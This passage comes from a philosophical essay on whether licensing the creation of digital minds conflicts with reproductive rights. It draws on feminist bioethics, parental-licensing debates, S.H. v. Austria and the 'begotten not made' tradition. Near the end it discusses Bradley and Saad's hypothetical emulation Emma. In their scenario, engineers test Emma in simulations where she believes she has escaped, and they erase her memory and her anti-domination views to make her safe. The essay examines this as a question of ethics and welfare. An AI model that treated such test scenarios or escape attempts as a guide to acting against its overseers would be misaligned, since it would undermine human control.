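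A liberal can also answer that unequal access is a reason to widen the liberty. If poor women cannot afford IVF, the state could pay for it, making the liberty worth as much to them as to anyone else. Robertson did not think procreative liberty required this, but he praised the philosopher Dan Brock's unpublished work, including a paper on whether a basic health benefits package should cover new reproductive technologies. Fox notes that prospective parents in the United States face no official limits on using sperm banks, egg vendors or surrogacy agencies to choose a child's characteristics, so money probably matters more than law there.

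Callahan and Roberts would accept part of this answer. They do not support a complete ban on assisted reproduction, partly because policing it might do more harm than the practice itself, and they suggest public funding to extend its use beyond the affluent. But they also object to the market's effects on people who never use a clinic. They argue that trade in eggs and pregnancies undervalues women's reproductive labour, exaggerates the importance of genes and devalues the genes of people of colour. Subsidies would not address these effects and might make them worse.

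Robertson's distinction between rights and policy helps supporters of licensing. If creating digital minds is only a matter of policy, legislators may regulate it on the basis of broad social forecasts, which he would not accept as grounds for limiting a fundamental right.

### Whether the right depends on the body

The evidence about forced treatment suggests that reproductive rights matter so much because, without them, the state can take control of women's bodies. Callahan and Roberts report that women of colour and women born abroad had undergone more than eighty percent of court-ordered caesareans. A licence to create a digital mind does not involve surgery, pregnancy or contraception, so reproductive rights might seem not to apply.

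Neither Roberts nor Rao draws this conclusion, though Callahan and Roberts provide some support for it by arguing that Robertson's emphasis on genes reflects a male point of view, and that women may care more about experiencing pregnancy, childbirth, nursing and parenting. Of these experiences, creating a digital mind could involve only parenting.

However, the body cannot be the whole basis of the right, because men also have a right to have children, and few people would say that it amounts to control over their own bodies. Reproductive justice includes a right to raise children in addition to bodily autonomy. In *The Genetic Tie* (1995), Roberts argues that a genetic link should be the basis for a more important social relationship between parents and children, without excluding other bonds. She adds that Black Americans have traditionally given blood ties less weight in defining family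 than white Americans have. Someone who wanted to raise a digital child could use these arguments to claim an interest in parenthood, but the claim would lack the bodily element that makes state control of reproduction so frightening, and would be closer to an adoptive parent's interest.

Brain emulation is a partial exception because it might require scanning the creator's brain. A law that stopped a woman from having the scan would restrict what she could do with her body, but stopping her from running the emulation would not.

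### How the created mind would live

Ryan's objection and the third right of reproductive justice both suggest that the creator's freedom should not be the only concern. For a digital mind, the important questions might be whether it has enough computing power to function well, whether it can stop working, and who would look after it if its creator went bankrupt. Supporters of reproductive justice have not proposed this test, but they have encouraged others to adapt their ideas. *Separation at birth due to safeguarding concerns*, an article about mothers whose newborn babies the authorities remove, reports that a group of scholars invited people in 2006 to reinvent the framework for new settings.

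The extension needs another step, because the third right belongs to parents, and a parent's right to raise a child in a safe place is different from the child's own claim to live in one. Callahan and Roberts's account of respect could supply that step, since a digital mind that was a person would be owed the conditions it needed to thrive.

Even so, reproductive justice does not obviously support licensing. When a poor woman's flat is damp, its supporters want the flat repaired, and they would be appalled if an official stopped her from having a baby. By the same reasoning, if a woman wanted to raise a digital child but could afford only an unreliable computer, the state should help her get a better one before it considered refusing permission. A company differs because it chooses the design, the hardware and the workload, so if its minds would live badly, the cause is usually a decision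 it could change. Requiring a company to meet conditions before it creates a mind is therefore consistent with helping poor parents instead of screening them.

Roberts's work also gives licensing officials a reason to examine the digital mind's prospects rather than the applicant's character, because judging whether someone is fit to be a parent leaves more room for prejudice than checking whether a system has backup power.

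### Slaveholders and the children of enslaved women

Under American slavery, a man could own his own children. In *The Genetic Tie*, Roberts explains that a child's tie to an enslaved mother was critical to its status, while a slaveholder's tie to his children with enslaved women had no legal significance. A Virginia law of 1662 made children slave or free according to their mother's condition. Slaveholders could therefore increase their property by fathering children with enslaved women, and owed those children nothing as fathers. Roberts's later book *Killing the Black Body* (1997) describes slaveholders' financial interest in enslaved women's childbearing. Some slaveholders left unborn children to their heirs.

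Roberts uses slavery to show that law and culture determine what a genetic tie means. One could extend this argument to warn that creators of digital minds might claim to be parents when they want permission to create a mind, and owners when they want to sell or delete it. Copying makes the resemblance to slavery closer. If a digital mind is property, its copies will presumably be property too, so its status would pass to them much as an enslaved mother's status passed to her children, and the owner would profit from each new copy.

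Roberts's history should not be used to suggest that today's chatbots are slaves. Enslaved people were plainly persons, and slaveholders had no excuse for treating them otherwise, whereas researchers have real doubts about whether any present AI system has interests. Roberts also describes what slaveholders did to mothers, who had no secure right to keep or raise their own children, and a digital mind that a company built from scratch would have no such mother. Her history does give lawmakers a good reason to deny a creator the protection that parents have if he also claims to own the mind he creates.

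### What a right for developers could cost women

If courts held that AI developers had a right to procreate, lawsuits about data centres would help to decide what the right meant for everyone. This prediction is speculative, and feminist critics of Robertson did not make it, but there is a discouraging example in American law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it violated freedom of contract, a right that had mainly helped employers. The Court later abandoned that approach, and *Lochner* became shorthand for judges inventing rights. Dissenting justices then cited it against rights that mattered to women, Justice Black in *Griswold*, on contraception, and Justice Rehnquist in *Roe*, on abortion.

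Something similar could happen to the right to procreate. Judges who wanted to uphold sensible rules for AI companies might make the right easier to override, and a woman who challenged a restriction on fertility treatment would then have weaker protection. Another concern, raised by Callahan and Roberts, is that apparently neutral liberties tend to favour people with money and power. They report that the man had won custody of his genetic child in every American surrogacy dispute that had reached a court when they wrote. AI companies would have far more to spend on lawyers than those men did.

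Courts could reduce the danger by giving companies less protection than people under the same right. But a right that covers very different claims is also harder to defend politically. *Drafting injustice*, an article on the fall of *Roe*, supports reproductive justice but warns that the sharpness of a rights claim can get lost in such a broad approach. Extending the right to software developers would make the claim much less sharp.

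Licensing could also hurt women if legislators accepted that creating a digital mind was procreation but still required a licence for it. Opponents of IVF could cite that law as evidence that the state may license procreation. Supporters of licensing who care about women's rights therefore have a practical reason to insist that creating digital minds is not procreation, but this is not evidence that they are right.

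## Why natural conception needs no licence and fertility clinics do

Couples need nobody's permission to conceive through sex, but in many countries they can get IVF only from a legally authorised provider. In *S.H. and Others v. Austria*, the European Court of Human Rights listed twenty-five European countries that regulated IVF by legislation in 2007, and eight others that relied on clinical practice, professional guidelines, decrees or general constitutional principles. Austria allowed only specialist doctors in specially equipped hospitals or surgeries to provide assisted reproduction. They could treat only couples who were married or living as though married, and only if other reasonable treatment had failed or had no reasonable chance of success.

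People who object to licensing digital minds compare the creator to a couple who conceive naturally and need no permission. But creating a digital mind usually takes equipment and expert help, as IVF does, so the creator may have more in common with a fertility clinic or its patients. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowing why the law treats couples who conceive naturally differently from couples who use IVF. Some philosophers have looked for a good reason for the difference and doubt that there is one.

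### LaFollette's argument for licensing parents

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, argues that the state should require every parent to have a licence. He begins with activities that already require a licence, such as driving and medicine, and identifies what they have in common. His argument has four premises.

1. If an activity can harm other people, and doing it safely takes competence, then regulating it is desirable in theory.
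2. If there is also a moderately reliable test of that competence, the state ought to regulate the activity, all things considered.
3. Bringing up children can do them great harm, and many people lack the competence to do it safely.
4. A moderately reliable test for very bad parents exists, or researchers could develop one.

LaFollette defends the first two premises by pointing out that few people would abolish driving or medical licences, even though driving tests fail some good drivers who freeze and medical schools end some people's lifelong dreams. For the third premise, he cites estimates that American parents abused or neglected more than half a million children a year. The fourth is the least secure, and he admits that he cannot say "emphatically" that accurate tests exist. He asks only for a test that would exclude the worst parents, because he doubts that anybody could reliably pick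 out the best.

LaFollette's proposed licence covers raising a child rather than conceiving one. An unlicensed couple could still have a baby, but the state might take the baby away and put it up for adoption. He replies to the objection that people have a right to have children by arguing that the right is conditional. He holds that people have a right to rear children only if they meet minimal standards, just as they have a right to drive only if they are competent.

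He adds that even the right to free speech has limits, since the law forbids slander. This example does not help him much, because the law punishes slander afterwards and does not make anyone prove in advance that they will not commit it. To justify a licence, he also has to defend prior restraint. He argues that its burden is small compared with the harm to maltreated children. He says most applicants would pass, and those who failed could apply again and would keep all their other freedoms. But refusal is not a small burden for someone who wants a child, because nothing can replace bringing up a child in the way that taking the bus can replace driving.

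Danaher (2015), in *Should prospective parents have to apply for licences?*, writes that many people will find the idea of licensing parents "both absurd and offensive". LaFollette suspects that people dislike it because they believe parents own their children or have natural sovereignty over them. He thinks this belief is abhorrent and encourages maltreatment. If he is right, creators of digital minds deserve more scrutiny than parents, because many of them will claim to own what they create.

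In the 1980 article, LaFollette also argues from consistency. States investigate people who want to adopt, and he thinks they should, so he concludes that other children deserve the same protection. He would accept a weaker scheme if it worked, with tax incentives for licensed parents and closer attention from protective services to everyone else. In *Licensing parents revisited* (2010), LaFollette develops the parallel between parents and professionals. He also states that the benefits of a licensing programme must outweigh any theoretical reasons against it. Pušić quotes this condition in *A Non-Ethical Argument Against Parental Licensing* and thinks parental licensing fails it.

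### Botterell and McLeod on the right to reproduce

Andrew Botterell and Carolyn McLeod, who are adoptive parents, agree with LaFollette that the present position is inconsistent, but they do not conclude that all parents need a licence. In *Not for the faint of heart*, they examine the best arguments they could find for vetting only adoptive parents, and argue that each either applies to other parents too or does not justify vetting anybody. They are unsure which system of licensing, if any, they would endorse.

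One defence of licensing adoptive parents but not biological ones is that only biological parents exercise a right to reproduce, which protects them from licensing. This defence resembles the objection to licensing the creation of digital minds. Botterell and McLeod reject it in *Can a Right to Reproduce Justify the Status Quo on Parental Licensing?* and extend their reply to surrogacy in *Licensing Parents in International Contract Pregnancies* (2016).

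They argue that many people whom the law does not vet have not reproduced. One example is a couple who, like Hall's infertile man, rely on a surrogate, a donated egg and donated sperm. A right to reproduce cannot be what protects this couple from vetting. They might answer that the child would not exist without them, but the same is true of the doctor who performed the IVF, and nobody thinks the doctor has reproduced. A regulator could give the same reply to critics who claim that anyone who causes a digital mind to exist has procreated.

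Some people who use surrogates do pass on their genes, and in their case Botterell and McLeod question whether there is a right to reproduce. They accept a right to become a parent and a right to bodily autonomy. But they think people who specifically want a genetic child often exaggerate how much family resemblance depends on genes, or wrongly believe that parents love adopted children less. This argument is less convincing than their point about the surrogate's clients, because a wish can rest partly on mistakes and still matter a great deal to the person who has it. They also say they are only summarising the case against a right to reproduce.

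Still, the two rights they accept do not support the present rules. Adoptive parents want to become parents too, and the state vets them. Bodily autonomy protects sex and pregnancy, but it does not obviously entitle anyone to a laboratory procedure. However, according to Barry and Leland's *Do Parental Licensing Schemes Violate the Rights of Biological Parents?*, the philosopher S. Matthew Liao thinks one can reject licensing for biological parents on principle while accepting it for adoptive ones.

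Natalie Gamble, a British solicitor whom Botterell and McLeod quote, objects that it is unfair to make infertile people "jump through hoops" that fertile couples avoid. A woman who wanted to raise a digital child because she could not have a human one could make the same complaint. Botterell and McLeod answer that Gamble assumes what she needs to prove, because assisted reproduction is like sex in some ways and like adoption in others. People who adopt and people who use a clinic both need somebody else's help, so the state can require a licence before they get it.

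### Interference with pregnancy

The most convincing reason for exempting natural conception is what the state would have to do to enforce a licence. McLeod and Botterell summarise Daniel Engster's argument that a woman who became pregnant by accident without a licence would have to consider an abortion or face losing the baby after nine months of pregnancy. If she hid the pregnancy, she would go without medical care, at some risk to herself and the child. Men would not face choices as distressing as these. Women would also, on average, find it harder than men to leave a partner who failed the test, because women usually lose more money when couples separate.

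LaFollette says little about the bodily interference needed to prevent unlicensed conception, and his comparison with driving obscures it, because an official can refuse a driving licence without doing anything to the applicant's body. Engster's argument shows why a state should leave natural conception alone even if parents do as much harm as LaFollette believes.

The argument gives much less protection to patients of fertility clinics. As McLeod and Botterell point out, nobody becomes pregnant through IVF by accident, so the state could require permission before there was any pregnancy to interfere with. A refusal would deny a patient a treatment she wanted, which may be a severe loss, but it would not force her to have an abortion or take away her baby.

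### Donor sperm and ease of policing in *S.H. v. Austria*

A licence for assisted reproduction is also easier to enforce than one for natural conception, because officials can inspect a clinic. *S.H.* partly concerned whether a government may regulate one method of conception and not another for this reason. The Grand Chamber eventually upheld Austria's restrictions.

One of the women in the case had blocked fallopian tubes and an infertile husband, so she needed IVF with donated sperm, which the law forbade. If her tubes had been open, she could lawfully have been inseminated with donated sperm. The government explained that the state could not monitor insemination effectively because it was so easy to do, and that people had long used it. A ban on it would therefore have achieved little.

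At first, a chamber ruled for the couple by six votes to one, holding that this treatment was discriminatory. Because IVF and donor insemination were each lawful, the government needed particularly persuasive reasons to forbid combining them. The only reason specific to this ban was that it made policing easier, and the chamber thought that efficiency mattered less than "particularly important interests" of the people concerned.

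The Grand Chamber was not persuaded. It wanted to judge the ban as part of the whole Austrian law, and it denied that the exemption for insemination was only about policing. Austrian society had long tolerated insemination and had come to accept it. The court took the exemption as evidence of a "careful and cautious approach" by a legislature trying to reconcile its principles with social realities.

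On the question of policing alone, the chamber had the better view. If a practice is harmless, officials have no reason to stop people just because they are easy to find. If it is harmful, a state may reasonably stop the cases it can reach, just as the police fine the speeding drivers they catch. Ease of enforcement can therefore limit how far a rule reaches, but the rule needs some other justification. The Grand Chamber did not argue otherwise, since it relied on social acceptance instead. But that test favours old techniques over new ones whatever harm they do. Austria's choice was also unusual, since according to the judgment, countries that allowed sperm donation did not generally distinguish between insemination and IVF.

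### Third parties and public money

Conception by sex involves two people, while IVF always involves medical staff and sometimes donors or a surrogate. The Austrian government stressed this difference in *S.H.*, saying that the central issue was how far a state must accept third parties helping a couple to have a child.

The involvement of doctors is a good reason to license clinics. LaFollette's criteria fit clinics better than they fit parents, because a careless clinic can injure a patient or implant the wrong embryo, the work takes training, and an inspector can examine the laboratory and its records. In this respect the double standard is smaller than it looks, because a couple who conceive at home need no doctor, and a licensed clinic must show that it can treat patients competently, not that its patients would be good parents. According to McLeod and Botterell, the United Kingdom also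 screens people who become parents through surrogacy or embryo donation.

Some people argue that the state must vet parents when it places a child with them, but not when it allows people to conceive. McLeod and Botterell reply that this argument justifies vetting in only some adoptions. In private and international adoptions, the state often has no responsibility for the child at any point, but it vets the parents anyway.

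Public spending explains even less of the difference in licensing. In 1999 Austria set up a fund to subsidise lawful IVF. A government that pays for treatment can decide which treatment to pay for, but this does not entitle it to stop couples from paying for their own. Public hospitals also deliver the babies of people who conceived by sex, and nobody thinks this gives officials a say in who may conceive.

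### Predicting who would maltreat a child

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people apply for a parenting licence and 20 of them would maltreat a child. A test catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would maltreat a child | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Would not maltreat a child | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

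The test protects children by reducing the share of approved parents who would maltreat a child from 2% to less than 0.5%. But only 16 of the 114 people it refuses, about one in seven, would have maltreated a child. Most of these refusals are mistakes, even though the test is fairly accurate, because harmless applicants greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants were dangerous, the same test would refuse 240 people, 160 of them correctly.

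The best evidence that LaFollette offered in 1980 was weaker than this invented test. Researchers at Nashville General Hospital used a short questionnaire to place 20% of the people they interviewed in a risk group. A year later, a major breakdown between parent and child was four to five times as common in that group as in the low-risk group. If everyone else counted as low risk, using the questionnaire to decide who could be a parent would have refused one applicant in five and still missed about half of the families that broke down. Experts continued to disagree about prediction. McLeod and Botterell cite an exchange from around 1990 in which Claudia Mangel examined whether licensing was feasible and two critics, Michael Sandmire and Michael Wald, argued that no reliable tools could predict abuse.

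One of LaFollette's two replies is that a test does not have to be perfect. He would accept a considerably less reliable test when an activity could do enormous harm and the restriction is minor than when the harm is small and the restriction heavy. This rule is sensible, but it does not clearly help him, since maltreatment is a grave harm and childlessness is a heavy burden.

His other reply is that people could take the test again. If the 114 people refused in the example did so and the test's errors were random, about 13 dangerous applicants and 10 harmless ones would fail again. After a third attempt, 10 dangerous applicants and only one harmless one would still be refused, though half of the dangerous applicants would have a licence. However, the errors would probably not be random. LaFollette suggests using the fact that most abusive parents were themselves maltreated as children, and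 an applicant's childhood would be the same at every test. A harmless applicant who was maltreated might therefore fail every time.

A less drastic option would be to use the same test only to decide which families to visit, without refusing anyone a licence. This is close to LaFollette's fallback proposal. Pušić would probably still object, because he thinks parental licensing would subject too many people to unnecessary tests.

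The difficulty of predicting how people will behave as parents does not explain why the law treats clinics differently. There is no reason to think officials can predict this better for infertile couples than for fertile ones. Unreliable prediction is an objection to judging any would-be parent, whether or not they use a clinic, but not to checking a clinic's equipment and staff.

### Abuse by officials

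LaFollette also considers the risk that officials would refuse people they dislike. He sees no reason to expect this more often than in other kinds of licensing, and he thinks that appeals and repeated tests before different officials would protect applicants. This is too optimistic, because the eugenic sterilisation laws that the US Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell* are a better guide than driving tests to what governments do when they control reproduction. Appeals do little to protect applicants when the law itself discriminates against them.

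*The Right to Reproduce*, a chapter on feminist bioethics, argues that feminists should ground the right in the need to protect marginalised groups from anti-natalism, meaning social pressure not to have children. On this view, the right matters most to people whose children the majority does not want born. It must therefore also cover fertility treatment, where officials can discriminate too. Austria's law allowed treatment only for couples, so a single woman could not have a doctor inseminate her, although nothing stopped her from conceiving by sex.

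The danger of abuse therefore counts against vetting either patients or fertile couples, but much less against rules about the competence of providers. An official could still use those rules to close a clinic that served an unpopular group, for example by claiming that its freezers were faulty, but a court could check that claim.

### A company's data centre and a computer at home

The best reason for exempting natural conception does not apply to a company that wants to run digital minds in a data centre, because refusing it permission would not interfere with anybody's pregnancy. Enforcement would also be fairly easy, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. If the state has a good reason to intervene, such as the risk of mass suffering, officials could therefore act on it without great intrusion. As in *S.H.*, the lack of intrusion does not show that such a reason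 exists.

Licensing the creation of digital minds could still be abused. Ministers could give licences to friendly firms or refuse to approve minds that might criticise the government. These dangers are good reasons for appeals and published criteria, as in broadcasting, but they are unlike the danger that a state will try to stop a despised group from having children.

Unreliable prediction is a more serious difficulty, though it takes a different form. Officials would assess a system and the company's plans for it instead of a person's temperament. Copies of one design start out alike, so mistakes about the first might help in judging the next. But without an agreed test for suffering in machines, or any idea how many designs would be miserable, a regulator could not work out how often it was refusing harmless designs or approving miserable ones. LaFollette's rule allows a weaker test for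 companies than for parents, because the possible harm is vast and a company that fails can change its design and apply again. The rule still requires some evidence that the test works, so a regulator would at first have to concentrate on things it could check.

Suppose a woman has a brain emulation of herself and wants to run it on her home computer. To stop her, officials might have to search her home or monitor her computer. Her claim to be left alone would rest on privacy, which is a reason to limit searches more than a reason to let her create minds without permission. If the emulation needed more computing power than she had at home, she would have to rent it, and the supplier would be in much the same position as a fertility clinic. The state could then make permission a condition of the service without entering her home.

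A state that licensed data centres but exempted home computers would be treating creators of digital minds differently partly because data centres are easier to police. The chamber in *S.H.* objected to a distinction of this kind, but the couples in that case had equally strong reasons for wanting a child. A company running a data centre wants a product, while a woman creating a mind at home may want something much more personal, so the exemption would favour the creator with the stronger claim. The exemption would be harder to defend on the Grand Chamber's reasoning, since no society has a long-accepted practice of running emulations at home.

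The exemption would also leave some minds unprotected in the home, where cruelty is easiest to hide. Running one emulation at home resembles a single birth, at least in scale, but cheaper hardware might let the same woman run a thousand copies. LaFollette's rule would then apply to her much as it applies to the company, because the possible harm would have grown while the burden of applying for a licence stayed the same.

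## Whether making a digital mind is reproduction or manufacture

The objection to licensing from procreative liberty works only if creating a digital mind falls within the right to procreate. A company that runs digital minds in a data centre and a woman who runs her own emulation at home both create new minds, but neither does so the way parents do. Robertson's genetic definition of procreation excludes both cases. But some of his reasons for valuing procreation have little to do with genes, so the definition alone can't decide whether the right applies. A fairer test is to list the features that lead people to call an act reproduction and ask which of them creating a digital mind could share.

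### Five marks of reproduction

Genetic descent is the most obvious mark of reproduction, and many people care a great deal about the ties it gives a child to parents, grandparents and cousins. But a woman who gives birth using a donated egg has no genetic tie to the baby, and few people would say she had not had a child.

Gestation might matter because a pregnant woman carries the child in her body for nine months, at some risk to herself. Fathers don't do this, and neither do mothers who use a surrogate.

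Resemblance to the maker doesn't prove much about whether making a digital mind is reproduction, since a self-portrait also resembles its painter. Resemblance might still matter because people want to leave something of themselves behind, but children can take after a great-aunt rather than a parent, and an adopted son may have his father's accent and jokes without any of his genes.

The intention to rear a child might mark an act as reproduction, because it connects the act to the years of care that usually follow. Robertson relied on this intention when he doubted that a donor who will never raise the child is exercising procreative liberty. But a man who fathers a child by accident and leaves has still reproduced, as has a woman who plans from the start to give her baby up for adoption.

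The last mark, creation for the child's own sake, is the hardest to define, because there is no child to benefit until the parents have acted. A looser version is that the parents want a child so that they can love it and make it happy, and not mainly to get something out of it. Many human parents fall short of this, having had children to work the farm, inherit a title or save a marriage. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, considers parents who would clone a sick child to obtain a matching kidney or bone marrow. If the parents had wanted another child anyway, their motives would be mixed, as most people's are.

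No single mark is necessary, then, but every undisputed human case has either genetic descent or gestation. Hall's infertile man uses donors and a surrogate and has neither, so she denies that he has reproduced. All the human cases also end with a human baby, but adding that to the list would settle the question about digital minds by definition.

Creating a digital mind involves no genes or pregnancy, so it is not reproduction in the ordinary sense. The objector can still argue that reproduction is worth protecting because of resemblance, rearing and care for the child's own sake, and that an act with enough of these features deserves the same protection.

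### Begotten or made

One tradition holds that having a child is fundamentally different from making something. It takes its vocabulary from the Nicene Creed, which calls Christ "begotten, not made". A father begets a child who shares his nature, whereas a craftsman makes something of a different nature from his own. The theologian Oliver O'Donovan applied the contrast to fertility medicine in *Begotten or Made?* (1984). In a first-chapter passage that appears in Humanitas' *Considering the theology, the technology & the ethics of manufacturing babies*, he describes the problem as the position of human begetting in a culture "overwhelmed by 'making'".

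O'Donovan thought that people who start making human beings stop loving them. Writing about scientists who created embryos by IVF for research, in a passage quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *ambiguously human*, he said that what people make becomes something "at our disposal". He did not think that using equipment was enough to turn begetting into making. According to The Gospel Coalition's review of his book, *Begotten or Made?*, he regarded randomness as one of the features that most distinguish the two. In an extract in Mars Hill Audio's *against hacking babies*, he also argued that IVF most clearly becomes an act of making when clinics fit human fertilisation into "the general demands of an administrative system".

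The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the best-known secular version of the argument after the birth of Dolly the sheep. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) says that in natural procreation people give existence to a child by what they are, whereas in cloning they do so by what they intend and design. He says a maker stands above the thing he makes, "not as an equal but as a superior". Parents who conceive naturally also accept "whatever child this child turns out to be". Kass thinks this acceptance matters morally because, in accepting the child, parents acknowledge that it is not their possession and will one day replace them.

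The Council took up the same contrast. It did not object in principle to artificial help with conception. Its members thought IVF still counted as begetting because the child comes from the union of two people's egg and sperm and nobody controls the outcome. They thought cloning was different because the cloners would choose the child's whole genetic make-up in advance. The members all agreed that nobody should clone children, although they did not all accept every argument in the report.

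On these criteria most digital minds are manufactured, much more clearly than a clone is. A clone begins as a baby whom a woman carries and whose experiences are its own. Kass once reassured readers about laboratory conception by pointing out that such life "will still come from preexisting life", with "no new formation from the dust of the ground" (in Mars Hill Audio's *on babies and words*). A company that trains a mind from scratch would come close to the new formation that he said nobody was contemplating.

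Randomness is of limited use in distinguishing reproduction from manufacture, because developers of neural networks also usually start from random numbers and cannot fully predict what training will produce. But when developers dislike the result, they adjust the system and train it again, whereas parents bring up the child they have. Kass's emphasis on acceptance therefore fits digital minds better than O'Donovan's emphasis on chance.

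The tradition has two weaknesses as a guide to law. Some of its supporters rest it on religious premises that many citizens reject. The Catholic theologian William E. May, for instance, argues that a human being should come from an act of personal love because Christ, the uncreated Word, did, although he thinks good moral reasoning leads to the same conclusion. The case is also hard to put to a general audience. The New Atlantis (2015), a journal that restated the argument against cloning children, conceded that Americans struggle to articulate it, partly because their culture increasingly separates sex from procreation.

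The other weakness is that a loving conception cannot be the source of a child's equality with its parents. The Council admits in a footnote that many people conceive children in casual, loveless or brutal acts, including rape. Those children are plainly their parents' equals. The Council could reply that they are equals because nobody designed them, but it would be odd to call a person inferior because somebody chose their genes. The argument is more convincing as a prediction that makers may come to think of what they have designed as theirs, which is hardly speculative for companies that expect to sell digital minds.

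### Habermas on the grown and the made

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises a similar worry without relying on theology. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he distinguishes what grows from what people make. A gardener or a doctor works with an organism that develops in its own way, whereas a carpenter imposes a shape on wood. Habermas fears that parents who select a child's traits treat the child as the carpenter treats the wood. She may then be unable to regard herself as the sole author of her life, and she can never be on equal terms with the person who designed her, because she cannot design that person in return. Parents also shape children through upbringing, but a teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject it, which she cannot do with her genes. Habermas allows intervention to prevent serious disease, because a doctor can presume that the future person would agree.

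In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) applies this contrast to machines. He thinks it would be wrong to program an intelligent machine to follow goals its makers had chosen, because it would then have no chance to choose its own life. Educating it would be acceptable, since it could later question what it had learned. He concludes that if people cannot hope to influence such machines through education, they should prevent machines from becoming persons at all.

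But Habermas's contrast assumes that something would have grown on its own. A child whose parents do not select her traits still gets a full set of genes, whereas a digital mind exists only if somebody programs it, and even one that learns everything by experience needs somebody to decide how it learns. If being made is itself an injury, everyone who creates a digital mind injures it, including the kindest couple. It makes more sense to ask whether the mind can examine the values it started with and change them.

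Liberals have several replies to the whole tradition. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, whom the Council quotes, warned that a society cuts itself off from vital experimentation if it bans unconventional ways of creating people merely because they defy nature and tradition. Ruth Macklin, whom Kass quotes, held that the ethics of a technique depend only on how the parents bring up the child and whether they love it as they would any other. Robertson argued that cloning would be no great departure, because people already practise artificial reproduction and early forms of genetic choice. Kass answered that defenders of IVF had once promised to draw a line before cloning, and were now using the lack of a line to justify it.

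Kass is right that an existing practice does not justify the next one. Macklin's reply is the strongest, but it does little to support a company's claim that making a mind is reproduction. If love and upbringing are what count, a mind that a couple create and raise may be as much their child as any other, but a mind that a firm builds to answer customer complaints is not anyone's child.

A liberal can also reply to Habermas that nobody chooses her own genes, so a child whose genes came by chance is no more the author of her life than one whose parents picked them. This is true, but it doesn't address the part of his worry that is about power. A person can reasonably resent someone else's decision about what she will want in a way that she cannot resent chance. Her resentment is most reasonable when the designer keeps profiting from the design.

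### Emma, an emulation made for work

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company named OpenMind that sets out in 2080 to emulate a human brain. Thousands of people volunteer for brain scans, and the company sets many of the emulation's parameters to averages across the volunteers. The result, Emma, is at first so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires. After the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. She needs another million years or so to think coherently.

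OpenMind then has to make her safe and useful. Its engineers put her in simulated situations, sometimes letting her believe she has escaped. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. By the time they let customers use her under supervision, she has lived through about ten million subjective years at this stage, in just under two years of ordinary time. Copies of her go through about ten billion more before general release.

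Bradley and Saad give six reasons why creating Emma is unlike most human procreation. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, with no plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her sake. It can foresee the harms it will do her and knows that they will not be mainly for her benefit. Because her training lasts so long, those harms far exceed those in a typical human life. To get one acceptable Emma, the company may have to create and destroy many unacceptable ones. The company has no welfare of its own, so creating her is not part of a worthwhile life for it, as having children is for many people. Finally, personal autonomy does not support its freedom to create her, because she would endanger humanity, and OpenMind would guard against that danger partly by restricting her own freedom to procreate.

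They argue that these reasons together make it plausible that OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her. One can agree without thinking that having children is generally wrong. They do not present her case as a prediction of how emulations will typically fare, and they do not claim that an AI cannot be both safe and well treated.

Most of the six reasons show that the act is wrong, but a wrongful act can still be reproduction. Kavka's couple, who conceive a child to sell into slavery, have reproduced. Emma's ancestry bears more directly on whether making her was reproduction. If 8,000 volunteers contributed equally to her, each would have given her about as much as an ancestor thirteen generations back gives, on average, to a person's genes. Nobody thinks of such an ancestor as a parent. OpenMind did the most to create Emma, but it contributed none of the scans.

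OpenMind might defend itself by saying that Emma's life is good on balance and that the alternative was not to create her, which is the non-identity problem again. Bradley and Saad answer with Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who punches a colleague in the nose and cannot justify it by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. They add that a later Emma's pleasures do not benefit an earlier Emma whom the engineers deleted.

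Almost everything that happens to Emma happens before anyone outside the company uses her. A regulator who examined only the finished design might find a cheerful, capable mind and approve it after ten billion years of testing had already happened. If training can be mistreatment, a licence that protected minds like Emma would have to cover training as well as release.

### Designing willing servants

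Suppose that OpenMind could avoid the misery by creating a mind that wanted to serve from its first moment. Steve Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-matic, that produces an artificial person to any specification at the press of a button. He argues that it is permissible to use the machine to make people who desire above all to serve. Chomanski (2023) reports in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* that Petersen compares the strength of this desire to that of the human desire to eat and drink.

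Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza give a more disturbing example, Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that wants to plunge into the sun. It knows that its makers gave it this wish, joyfully affirms it, and feels intense pleasure as it dissolves. They argue that if its mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe shows a lack of self-respect, so creating it is wrong. Other critics object that a designer who dictates a life plan interferes with the servant's autonomy, or prevents it from achieving what a person with its abilities normally could. Balistreri agrees with the philosopher Mark Walker that programming a slave to be happy does not change its condition.

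Chomanski accepts that making servile persons may well be immoral but argues that it should not be a crime, except perhaps where the servility is extreme. He compares the designer to a professor who wants an intellectual heir and gives a trusting student slanted career advice, so that she forms an overwhelming desire to become a philosopher. The professor behaves badly, but locking him up would be excessive. Slipping a mind-control pill into her water would be much worse, because the pill would override her existing capacity for judgement. Chomanski argues that programming a new mind cannot be like giving her the pill, since there is no earlier mind to override.

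Emma's history weakens this argument. Bradley and Saad point out that her makers cannot write in her values at the start, so they train her for a long time and erase beliefs she forms herself along the way. When she begins to think that humans should not dominate AI systems, the engineers delete the thought. This is comparable to the pill rather than the slanted advice. Developers of present language models also train them first on large amounts of text and adjust their behaviour afterwards. If a subject with values of its own ever existed before the adjustment, Chomanski's reassurance would not apply to it.

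Chomanski also has an argument that would count against licences. Suppose someone forbids the professor to advise any more students and locks him up when he ignores the ban. Chomanski finds this as excessive as locking him up straight away. But every licence ultimately depends on force, and a surgeon who keeps operating after losing her licence may well go to prison. If the example seems unfair, that is because bad career advice is a minor wrong, but the two sides dispute whether creating a servile person is one too.

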